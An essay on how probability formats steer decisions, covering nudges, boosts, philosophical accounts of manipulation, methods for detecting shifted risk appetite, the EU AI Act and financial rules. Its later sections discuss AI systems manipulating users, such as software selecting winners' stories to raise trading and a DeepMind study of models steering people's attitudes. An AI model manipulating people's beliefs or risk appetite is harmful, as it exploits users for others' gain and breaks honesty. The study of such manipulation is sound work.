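The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument that designers can't avoid influencing people. In *Nudge* (2008), they describe a school cafeteria where children tend to take whatever food is easiest to see and reach. The person in charge has to put the food in some order, and every order affects what the children eat. They call anyone in this position a choice architect. They propose arranging choices to make people better off "as judged by themselves", without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive.

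A forecaster is a choice architect too, because a probability has to be presented in some format, such as a word or a percentage, and every available format influences readers. Thaler and Sunstein are right that this removes one objection to steering, since nobody can reasonably criticise a forecaster just for having an influence.

Forecasters can't avoid influencing readers through their choice of format, but that doesn't justify choosing one to produce the action they prefer. Elections have a similar problem, because some name has to come first on the ballot paper, and being first can win a candidate extra votes. To avoid favouring one candidate, Ohio rotates the order of names from precinct to precinct, so that nobody gets the advantage everywhere.

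Rotation wouldn't work as well for forecasts. It is fair to candidates because the advantages roughly cancel out across precincts. If a tool randomly gave half of all road managers "20%" and the other half "20 in 100", it would favour neither action overall, but it wouldn't convey the risk any more accurately, and managers who misread the format they were given would still make mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein similarly point out that arranging the food at random would leave students at some schools with less healthy diets than students at others.

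Their argument is stronger once a designer has tested the alternatives. A company that knows one wording leads 60% of managers to salt and another leads 40% can't claim to have no influence, and it needs a reason even to keep the old wording. The reason could be that one wording is easier to understand, or that it helps managers act on their own priorities. Wanting more salting is a different kind of reason, which the company would have to defend separately.

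Neutrality can still be a good goal even though perfect neutrality is impossible. Dressel notes that defenders of value-free science still treat it as an aim, though they have long conceded that real scientists fall short of it. Influence also comes in degrees. A tool that shows the probability and how it was calculated probably influences people less than one that flashes a red warning, even if neither is perfectly neutral.

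Thaler and Sunstein's standard, that people should be better off as they themselves judge, is close to what it means for a display to be faithful to the user. The economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues have questioned whether this can serve as a standard, arguing that there may be no rational "inner agent" whose true preferences remain once psychologists have removed the effects of framing. If the manager prefers to salt after reading one format and not to after reading the other, a designer needs a further reason to call one of these her real preference. In the salting game, that reason is easy to find, because she wants to save money and we can calculate the cost of each action. It is much harder to find for a patient weighing a longer life against a painful treatment.

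### Informing people and building their skills

Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues set out an opposing ideal in *Five rules for evidence communication*, published in *Nature* in 2020. They advise experts to inform people, not persuade them. Their other rules are to offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and warn people in advance about misinformation. They are also wary of neat narratives. A forecaster following this advice might write that the road freezes on 20 of every 100 such nights and stays clear on the other 80, and add that the forecast is less reliable than usual because the cloud cover is uncertain.

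A forecaster who wants to inform managers rather than persuade them measures success by whether they understood the odds, not by how many of them salt the road. This rule helps the forecaster choose a format when one is easier to understand than another. It doesn't help when people understand two formats equally well but act on them differently, as seems to happen with some frequencies and percentages. In that case, the forecaster might do best to print both.

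Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff proposed "boosts" as another alternative to steering in *Nudging and Boosting* (2017). A boost builds people's competence to make their own decisions. For example, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found in 2001 that people could learn to convert probabilities into counts in under two hours and could still solve such problems weeks later. A forecaster could similarly teach the cost-loss rule. A manager who understood it could apply it to any forecast, including one from a tool designed to steer her.

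Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest that an intervention was probably a boost if the new behaviour lasts after the intervention stops, and probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British consultancy, reports an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US that allows a version of this test.

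In one task, participants imagined being a taxi driver taking a passenger to the airport. A reliable app showed that 15% of drivers were late by one route and 11% by the other. All participants learned that they had taken the second, better route. Some then learned that the passenger had caught the flight, and others that a truck had held them up and the passenger had missed it. One late trip is very weak evidence against an accurate 11% figure, but among people without AI help, the share who chose the worse route for their next trip was 32 percentage points higher after the missed flight. Among people who had to consult a chatbot before answering, the difference was only 10 points.

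A chatbot that gave advice also weakened the sunk-cost effect, in which people stick with something because they have already paid for it. When a better, free meeting room became available, having paid a lot for the old one raised the share of people who kept it by 29 percentage points without AI help and by 16 with the chatbot. A version that encouraged reflection without giving answers didn't significantly reduce the effect.

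BIT then took the chatbot away and gave participants a new sunk-cost problem about a cinema ticket, and the groups no longer differed significantly. By Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test, the chatbot that gave answers had worked as a nudge. The experiment is much less informative about whether a chatbot can teach, because the reflective version hadn't improved people's answers to the first sunk-cost problem, so there was no gain to carry over. The session also took most people less than ten minutes, and only 65% of those assigned to the reflective chatbot finished it, compared with 94% of those with no chatbot.

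Teaching people about probability takes time and their cooperation. A course won't help someone who has to decide about a flood tonight, and a government that texts 38 million farmers can't assume they all want one. Teaching makes more sense for people who use forecasts every day, such as road managers, because they can use what they learn in many decisions.

### When steering is easier to defend

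Steering is easiest to justify when people make a known mistake, share a goal and would agree that the steered decision serves it. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment came close, since they shared a goal, underused a good forecast and knew how the two-category message worked. If a designer had good evidence of such a mistake, insisting on the full probability would only leave users free to make decisions that were worse by their own standard.

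Harm to other people is a separate argument for steering the manager through the wording of a forecast. Suppose a freeze costs her budget $6,000, and accidents cost drivers another $14,000. Her own threshold for salting is a 16.7% chance of a freeze, while the threshold that counts everyone's losses is 5%. On a night with a 10% chance, a display faithful to her threshold would leave drivers in danger. But the town could deal with this openly by including the drivers' losses in her budget or ordering her to salt at 5%. Steering is easier to justify when nobody has time for such measures, for instance when a storm is hours away and people who stay will endanger rescuers.

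The case for neutrality is strongest where users differ, because steering them all towards one action ignores their differences, just as a single recommendation would. It is also strong when the designer doesn't know what users want. Someone who declines a treatment with a 90% chance of success may have misunderstood the number, or may understand it and dislike the side effects. A designer who assumes that such patients have misunderstood will also steer those who understand the number and don't want the treatment.

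Accountability is another reason to present forecasts neutrally. If a council sets a written rule to salt the roads at a forecast probability of 10%, residents can find out who chose the figure and argue for another. Neither they nor the manager may realise that anyone made a choice if a tool's designer produces the same result with an alarming colour. Roussos describes a related argument by the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois that science can guide democratic policy only if the public trusts it, and that this trust requires scientists to be motivated only by the search for truth. If a forecaster is caught trying to steer decisions, people could also lose trust in forecasters who don't.

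These democratic arguments are stronger against experts who steer people on their own initiative than against an elected government that openly chooses a cut-off for a public warning, since the values then come from the people's representatives. A private company that makes a forecasting tool has no such authority, but it can get consent from individual users, which matters for autonomy too. Dressel suggests that a limit on people's choices is illegitimate when it removes options they might care about, lacks their consent and results from scientists' values. A hidden cut-off in a public forecast could easily meet all three conditions, but a cut-off that the user sets herself has her consent and doesn't result from scientists' values.

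### Several formats, or the user's own threshold

One compromise is to show several formats together, such as "20%, or 20 nights in 100", along with the chance that the road stays clear. This lets readers notice when one wording worries them more than another. But the combination is itself a format, and one part of it may influence readers more than the rest. In Bolton and Katok's game, players who saw both a probability and a recommendation did at least as well as players who saw only one. So a combined display seems fairly safe, but there is little reason to expect it to cancel every framing effect.

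The alternative is a tool that calculates each user's threshold from their own costs. This is Jeffrey's second way out, a separate decision for each user. It would have been too much work for a scientist in 1956, but software can do it instantly for millions of people. But unlike the road manager, most people don't know their costs in money. A householder deciding whether to leave before a flood would have to put a price on her safety, her belongings and a night in a shelter.

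A tool could instead let her describe her attitude to risk in her own words, or infer it from decisions she has made. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods. In the study, 267 American participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices. They had a reason to write good instructions, because the AI's choices could determine their bonus. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 either a person's instructions or their first 13 choices, and measured how many of the new choices it predicted correctly.

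| What the AI knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two of their choices on easy questions | 68% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| An AI's description of their 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 of their choices | 74% |

Choices worked better than instructions, but only by about 0.4 of a decision in 13. Two choices on harder questions were enough to match the instructions. A standard economic model with a single measure of risk aversion did as well as the AI, predicting 75% of choices correctly.

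The instructions seem to have been worse mainly because people found them hard to write. They averaged 239 characters, while the AI's descriptions of the same people averaged 1,546 and predicted their choices about as well as a record of their choices did. Ellis and Huang also counted how often each person showed the common-ratio and common-consequence effects, inconsistencies that percentages and frequencies can strengthen or weaken. Each additional inconsistency reduced accuracy by 4.1 percentage points when the AI had instructions and by 2.6 points when it had choices. People with complicated attitudes to risk may find them especially hard to put into words.

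Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. People weren't good at telling which method suited them. When they had to pick one for the AI to use, 56% of those who did better with one method picked it, which could easily be luck (*p* = 0.13). So letting users decide how to convey their preferences is unlikely to solve the problem.

Ellis and Huang measured how well an AI could predict what people did next, not what they would choose on reflection. If the road manager habitually leaves the road untreated when the forecast is 20% because she discounts forecasts, an AI that learns from her choices will advise her to do it again. Advice based on her stated costs might serve her better, even if those costs predict her behaviour less well.

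### Questions that shape the answer

A tool that asks people about their preferences has to word its questions, so it also faces the problem of framing. BIT showed how strongly a number in a question can influence the answer. It asked participants whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a figure they knew was random, and then asked them to estimate the number. Among participants without AI help, changing the random figure from 100 to 50,000 raised the median estimate by about 24,000, while the true number is about 9,900.

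A form where the manager enters the cost of a freeze could have the same effect if it suggests a typical value. If she accepted a suggestion of $4,000, the tool would set her threshold at 25% and advise against salting when the chance of a freeze was 20%. If she accepted a suggestion of $10,000, her threshold would be 10% and the tool would advise salting that same night. In both cases she would believe the tool was following her own priorities, which could make its influence harder to notice than that of an ordinary recommendation.

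Inferring preferences from choices has a similar weakness. Because of the framing effect, someone's choices could look more cautious if the tool described every outcome as a gain than if it described the same outcomes as losses. Ellis and Huang showed participants the average payment and variability of every lottery, which may have encouraged them to think more like economists.

The model behind the tool can matter too. When the AI had both a person's instructions and her choices, and they pointed to different decisions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4. Two tools with the same information about a user could therefore give her different advice about risk.

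A more careful tool would collect users' thresholds in more than one way and show them when their answers conflict. Suppose the manager enters costs that imply a threshold of 16.7%, but says she would start to salt at 25% when she considers a series of example nights. On a night with a 20% chance, the tool could show her both figures and let her choose between them. On a night with a 40% chance, it could simply report that both answers favour salting.

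## When does steering become manipulation of risk appetite?

A forecaster who prints "20 nights in 100" because that wording makes road managers salt more often is steering them, but few people would call this manipulation. The word usually implies wrongdoing, and philosophers disagree about what the wrong is. Deciding what counts as manipulation is especially hard for risk appetite, because a tool can change how much risk someone accepts without telling her anything false.

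### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Its companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. For example, a salting tool would be manipulative in this way if it detected which nights a manager was tired and anxious and showed red warnings only on those nights.

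The usual objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that a lot of it happens in plain sight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention stays hidden, but a parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager wants.

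Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if someone dwells on a detail that hardly matters to the choice. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short in one of these ways. On this account, Iago manipulates Othello because he leads him into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

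Pressure is a problem for this account too. Someone can give in to nagging without any mistaken belief or inappropriate emotion. Noggle answered in 2025 that such pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, and that this is also a mistake, but it isn't clear that all pressure works this way.

Risk appetite raises a further difficulty for Noggle's account. A forecast can show that a belief is false, but no fact shows how much someone should pay to avoid a gamble with her own money, so the ideal for her risk appetite has to be her own considered trade-off. In Noggle's 1996 version, however, influence is manipulative only if the influencer regards the result as faulty. This seems too lenient, because a designer who sincerely thought savers too timid could excite them into buying shares without manipulating them.

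In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberate choice. The standard objection is that this definition covers too much. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may put someone off smoking without giving her new information, and a candidate who wears a suit to an interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes can't justify. Neither seems manipulative, so the definition depends on how much engagement counts as sufficient.

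Sunstein's account may also miss some cases of manipulation, because a good salesman can make a customer think hard about a one-sided set of facts. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators typically exploit people's reasoning rather than bypass it.

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, finding the feature of an influence that bothers people often matters more than agreeing on a definition of manipulation. For a forecasting tool, it helps to ask who gains from the influence, whether telling users about it would undo it, and whether they would endorse it.

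### A lender's rounded scores

Suppose a lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Its loan officers should approve an application only if the chance of repayment is above 80%. An outside company's tool calculates this chance and shows it to the officers rounded to the nearest 10%, so applications at 76% and 84% both appear as 80%. On average, approving the first loses a fifth of the profit on a repaid loan, and approving the second earns the same amount.

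The rounding errors roughly cancel out, so nobody gains from them. Nothing changes if the officers know about the rounding, much as the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment still benefited from a cut-off they knew about. The officers would probably endorse the rounding if they could see the exact figure when they wanted it.

Now suppose the supplier earns a fee for each approved loan and quietly rounds every score up. An application that scores 71% appears as 80%, and approving such applications loses, on average, an amount equal to 45% of the profit on a good loan. The supplier gains at the lender's expense, and some borrowers take on debts they can't repay. Officers who learned of the rounding would discount the scores, and the lender would surely object.

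This is deception, but it doesn't change anyone's risk appetite. The officers still want an 80% chance of repayment and are wrong about which applications offer it. The lender can catch the supplier with a simple calibration check, because only about 75% of the borrowers shown as "80%" will repay if their true chances are spread evenly.

### A trading app's success stories

A trading app that earns a fee on every trade could manipulate users with true stories, which is harder to catch. Suppose 100 users made a certain kind of trade, and 20 gained £500 each while 80 lost £200 each, an average loss of £60. The app then shows other users confident, true stories by some of the 20 winners.

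A trade that gains £500 or loses £200 breaks even on average when the chance of gaining is 200/700, or about 29%. Only 20% of people gained. A user who reads the stories and puts her chance at 35% will trade because of a false belief. Another user may know the 20% figure and trade anyway, because the stories make winning feel thrilling and losing feel unimportant. This second user behaves as if losing a pound mattered at most 63% as much as gaining one. If she would have refused the same odds before reading the stories, the app has raised her risk appetite.

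On average, the app gains and its users lose. Disclosure might only partly undo the effect of the stories. Suppose each one ended with "We chose this story because it makes people trade more. 80 in 100 users lost money on this trade." That should correct the first user's belief, but it might do little for the second, who already knew the odds. Vivid accounts have influenced clinicians and patients even when they had the figures. An influence that survives disclosure may still be manipulative, since people may know about it and be unable to resist it.

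Whether users would endorse being steered toward risk would depend on why they use the app. Someone who trades £20 a month for fun might welcome the excitement, but someone investing her retirement savings probably wouldn't want an app to make her bolder so that it could collect more fees.

A trading company's software could start showing users success stories without anyone planning it, by testing thousands of screens and keeping whichever ones raised trading. Philosophers disagree about whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone, and some say it can only do something "manipulation-like". Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence by someone who doesn't care whether the method reveals good reasons to the person influenced. That definition fits a company that measures how much its users trade but never checks whether they understand the odds.

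### A flood service that exaggerates

The flood service has much better motives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a river will flood a town tonight. For most households, being caught in a flood would be 20 times as bad as leaving, so they should leave if the chance is above 5%. The service knows that residents discount its warnings, so it announces a 40% chance.

Most residents benefit from the false figure. But for a man who depends on a ventilator, leaving may be much more dangerous, say a fifth as bad as the flood. He should leave only if the chance of a flood is above 20%. At 10% he should stay home, but the false figure leads him to go out in the storm.

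Disclosing that the forecasts were inflated would undo the effect and could do lasting damage. Residents who knew that "40%" meant 10% would divide the next warning by four, even if it was accurate. They could find out without a leak, because floods would follow only about one in ten of these warnings.

Whether residents would endorse an exaggerated flood forecast probably depends on when they are asked. Families who left before a flood might be grateful afterwards, but far fewer people would agree in advance to let the forecasting service announce any number it thought useful.

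Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, so manipulating the residents could be wrong even though they gain from it. Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal still fails to treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Many people hold the more moderate view that a serious enough danger can outweigh the presumption against manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Even then, it would usually be better to get the same result honestly if possible.

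The flood service can try honest methods first. It can give the 10%, describe what a metre of water would do to a ground-floor bedroom, and recommend that people leave unless moving is dangerous for them. The description may lower residents' thresholds for leaving by informing them about the loss, and the recommendation may do so through the service's authority, but residents can see both. If some people die who would have left had they been told "40%", the service has to weigh those deaths against deaths in later floods if people stop believing its warnings.

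The three accounts agree about most of these cases but for different reasons.

| Case | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness? | Makes people fall short of an ideal? | Engages too little reflection? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openly rounded scores | No | No | No |
| Scores secretly rounded up | Hidden, though it exploits only the officers' trust | Yes, through a false belief | Unclear, because officers may think hard about a false figure |
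| Success stories | Yes, if users can't tell how the app picks them | Yes, if users dwell on the winners or get too excited | Yes, unless users also get the odds and time to think |
| Exaggerated flood warning | Hidden, and it exploits fear | Yes, through a false belief | Probably, though any urgent warning leaves little time |

Accounts of manipulation disagree about the user who knows the odds and trades anyway. If the app tells her how it picks its stories, the influence is no longer hidden, and she has no false belief. The case against the app then depends on whether her excitement is out of proportion and whether she had a real chance to reflect. Both are hard to prove about one person, but researchers can measure whether the stories change the risks users accept.

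### How to detect a change in risk appetite

The lender and the residents could catch a false number by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but they couldn't detect a change in risk appetite that way, because every number on the screen may be correct. To detect such a change, a company or regulator has to run an experiment on users.

To separate beliefs from thresholds for acting, researchers randomly assign people to equivalent displays and record both what they believe and what they choose. Success stories have no exact equivalent, but a fair comparison would give all users the odds, then show some of them winners' stories and others stories drawn at random from everyone who traded. About four-fifths of the randomly drawn stories would describe losses. If the winners' stories still led to more trading, the app's selection of stories would be responsible.

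The questions about beliefs should cover how large people think the gains and losses would be, as well as how likely. Otherwise, the answers would not distinguish a display that taught users how bad a loss would be from one that frightened them. These questions can themselves make people think about risk, so it is safer to ask only a random subset of users, as Green and Chen did.

To estimate a threshold, researchers offer each person the same choice at many different probabilities and fit a curve such as

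*P*(acts) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*b* − *t*))),

where *b* is the probability the person believes, *t* is the threshold and *k* is how sharply her behaviour changes around it. At *b* = *t*, she acts half the time. A display that changes *k* makes people more or less consistent, while one that changes *t* makes them act at a different level of risk. Researchers should estimate *t* before people start to use the tool and again while they are using it. They also need a group without the tool, because a manager may become more cautious after a bad winter whatever is on her screen.

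Such an experiment doesn't have to be very large. If people's thresholds have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. If thresholds before and during use have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier measurement reduces this to about 70.

Suppose the road manager salts when the chance of a freeze is at least 30% before she gets a new tool, and at least 15% while she uses it. Her estimates of that chance haven't changed. Under the cost-loss rule, her implied ratio of loss to cost has doubled, from 3.3 (1/0.30) to 6.7 (1/0.15). With salt at $1,000 a night, she used to act as if a frozen road cost $3,333, and she now acts as if it cost $6,667.

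The change is large, but it has helped her by bringing her close to 16.7%, the best threshold in the salting game. The table assumes that the chance of a freeze on a given night is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 40%.

| She salts at | Implied loss-to-cost ratio | Share of nights salted | Average cost per night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% and above | 3.3 | 25% | $925 |
| 15% and above | 6.7 | 62.5% | $794 |
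| 5% and above | 20 | 87.5% | $894 |

A shift in the threshold is therefore not evidence of manipulation by itself. If a salt supplier had designed the tool and it had moved her threshold to 5%, she would salt seven nights in eight and pay $100 a night more than at 15%. That would still cost her slightly less than her old habit, so the supplier could truthfully say the tool had made her better off, but she might reasonably object that the supplier had used her to sell salt.

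The calculation is slightly different for gambles because the action itself is the risk. Someone who accepts an even-money bet only when the chance of winning is at least 60% weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, since 0.6/0.4 is 1.5. If an app lowers that minimum to 50%, she weighs them equally.

Researchers take the last measurement after removing the tool, as in Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test for telling boosts from nudges. If the manager stays at 15%, she may have learned what a freeze costs, or she may have picked up a habit. Asking her about the costs can help distinguish the two. If she now correctly says that a freeze costs six times as much as salt, she has probably learned something.

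Researchers can also test endorsement directly by describing two policies to her, salting at 30% and salting at 15%, with the average cost of each, and asking which she would choose. They shouldn't say which policy she followed while using the tool, because people tend to defend what they have already done. Asking her whether the tool has changed her would be much less useful, since the volunteers in Green and Chen's study showed little sign of noticing any change in themselves.

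### What European law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling, supplying or using certain manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

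The European Commission published guidelines on the article that same month. The guidelines treat a technique as manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases. The ban also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques during training, even if nobody intended them to. A company has a better defence if it took suitable precautions and the behaviour was incidental.

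The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion using considerations similar to the three questions above. Manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, whereas persuasion aims to benefit both. Persuasion also involves being open about the system's objectives and letting people consent. In one of their examples, an app that teaches a language with subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if users know about the techniques and freely agree to them.

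The trading app might meet the first two conditions if an AI model chose the stories. Using only true stories would not in itself be a defence. The Commission notes that the EU's Court of Justice held in a consumer protection case that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

It is harder to say whether the app appreciably impairs an informed decision when a user knows the odds and has only become bolder. One can argue that it does, because under the guidelines an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the possible effects of the AI system on the person's own behaviour. A user who doesn't know that the stories have raised her appetite for risk lacks knowledge of those effects. A court seems unlikely to accept this argument without evidence that her threshold moved, so experiments like the one above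 could matter in a legal case.

The requirement to show significant harm may be the biggest obstacle. An average loss of £60 is probably too small to count as significant for one user, although the guidelines also consider how many people a system affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible. A user who lost her life savings would have a much stronger case. The flood service's exaggeration is deceptive, but the harm requirement probably protects it in most cases, because a warning that gets people out of the way of a flood seldom does them significant harm. The lender's supplier could be at greater risk of breaching the article, which also covers harm to people other than the user, such as borrowers who take on ruinous loans.

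A separate part of Article 5 protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines' examples include advertising predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes and targeting older people with deceptive investment schemes.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for breaking these rules is high and partly subjective. The Commission wants a narrow interpretation because the fines are large. Its guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. Mild steering of risk appetite is therefore probably legal under Article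 5 even when a company profits from it, though consumer, data protection and platform laws may still apply.

### Financial rules

Financial regulators have long controlled what firms may tell investors. In the United States, Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's self-regulatory body, requires brokers' communications to be fair and balanced and forbids exaggerated or misleading claims. A customer's testimonial about investment performance must come with a prominent warning that it may not represent other customers' experience and doesn't guarantee future success. EU law similarly requires investment firms to provide information that is fair, clear and not misleading.

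An app that showed only winners would break these rules. But the rules mainly govern what a message says, so they are better suited to addressing false impressions of the odds than changes in how readers act on correct odds. Success stories could still make people bolder even if the app printed the required warning under each one.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, proposed a rule that would have addressed firms' influence on investors more directly, but later withdrew it. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) sought to stop brokers and advisers from using AI and similar technologies to influence investors in ways that harmed the investors and benefited the firm. Under such a rule, a regulator could have asked who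 gained from the success stories without first deciding whether they were manipulative.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with 13 others. It doesn't intend to issue final rules on any of them, and would have to issue a new proposal if it changed its mind.

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but that a general legal right could be too vague and too broad. He would start by prohibiting the worst practices. He compares some manipulators to thieves, a comparison that fits an app that collects fees by making people bolder much better than a flood service trying to save lives.

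### Company rules and laboratory tests

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. These rules combine parts of all three philosophical accounts with the question about disclosure.

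*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) announced a reorganised version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The new version's five values include honesty and transparency, human agency, and faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it. A saver who asks for cautious investments should therefore get them. The case is harder when a saver gives no instruction about risk, because the model's wording may then affect how much she takes.

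Only tests on people can show how a model affects its users, since rules like these just describe what a company wants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest such tests, which researchers at Google and Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. It covered public policy, finance and health.

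The researchers measured each participant's attitude, then randomly assigned participants to a condition without AI, one with "explicit steering" by a model, or one with "non-explicit steering". They then measured attitudes again and gave participants an opportunity to act. Google DeepMind (2026) also distinguishes a model's efficacy, or how well its manipulation works, from its propensity to attempt it. The company has added an exploratory warning level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, to track models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour.

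Random assignment and a measure of behaviour make this a much better test than asking a model whether it would manipulate anyone. But none of the steps Google DeepMind outlines measures risk appetite separately. The finance tasks come closest, but someone who invests more after talking to a model may expect a higher return, or may have become willing to accept more risk for the same return. The pension experiment by Choi and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations either.

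Researchers could test whether the steering model changes people's risk appetite by adding a few questions to the experiment. Before and after the conversation, they could offer each participant the same investment at several stated chances of loss, and ask a random subset how likely they really think a loss is. Suppose people in every group at first refuse the investment once the chance of loss passes 25%. The model has changed how much risk people will take if those who talked to it then accept a chance of up to 40%, the others stay at 25%, and all of them still believe the stated odds and understand the stakes.
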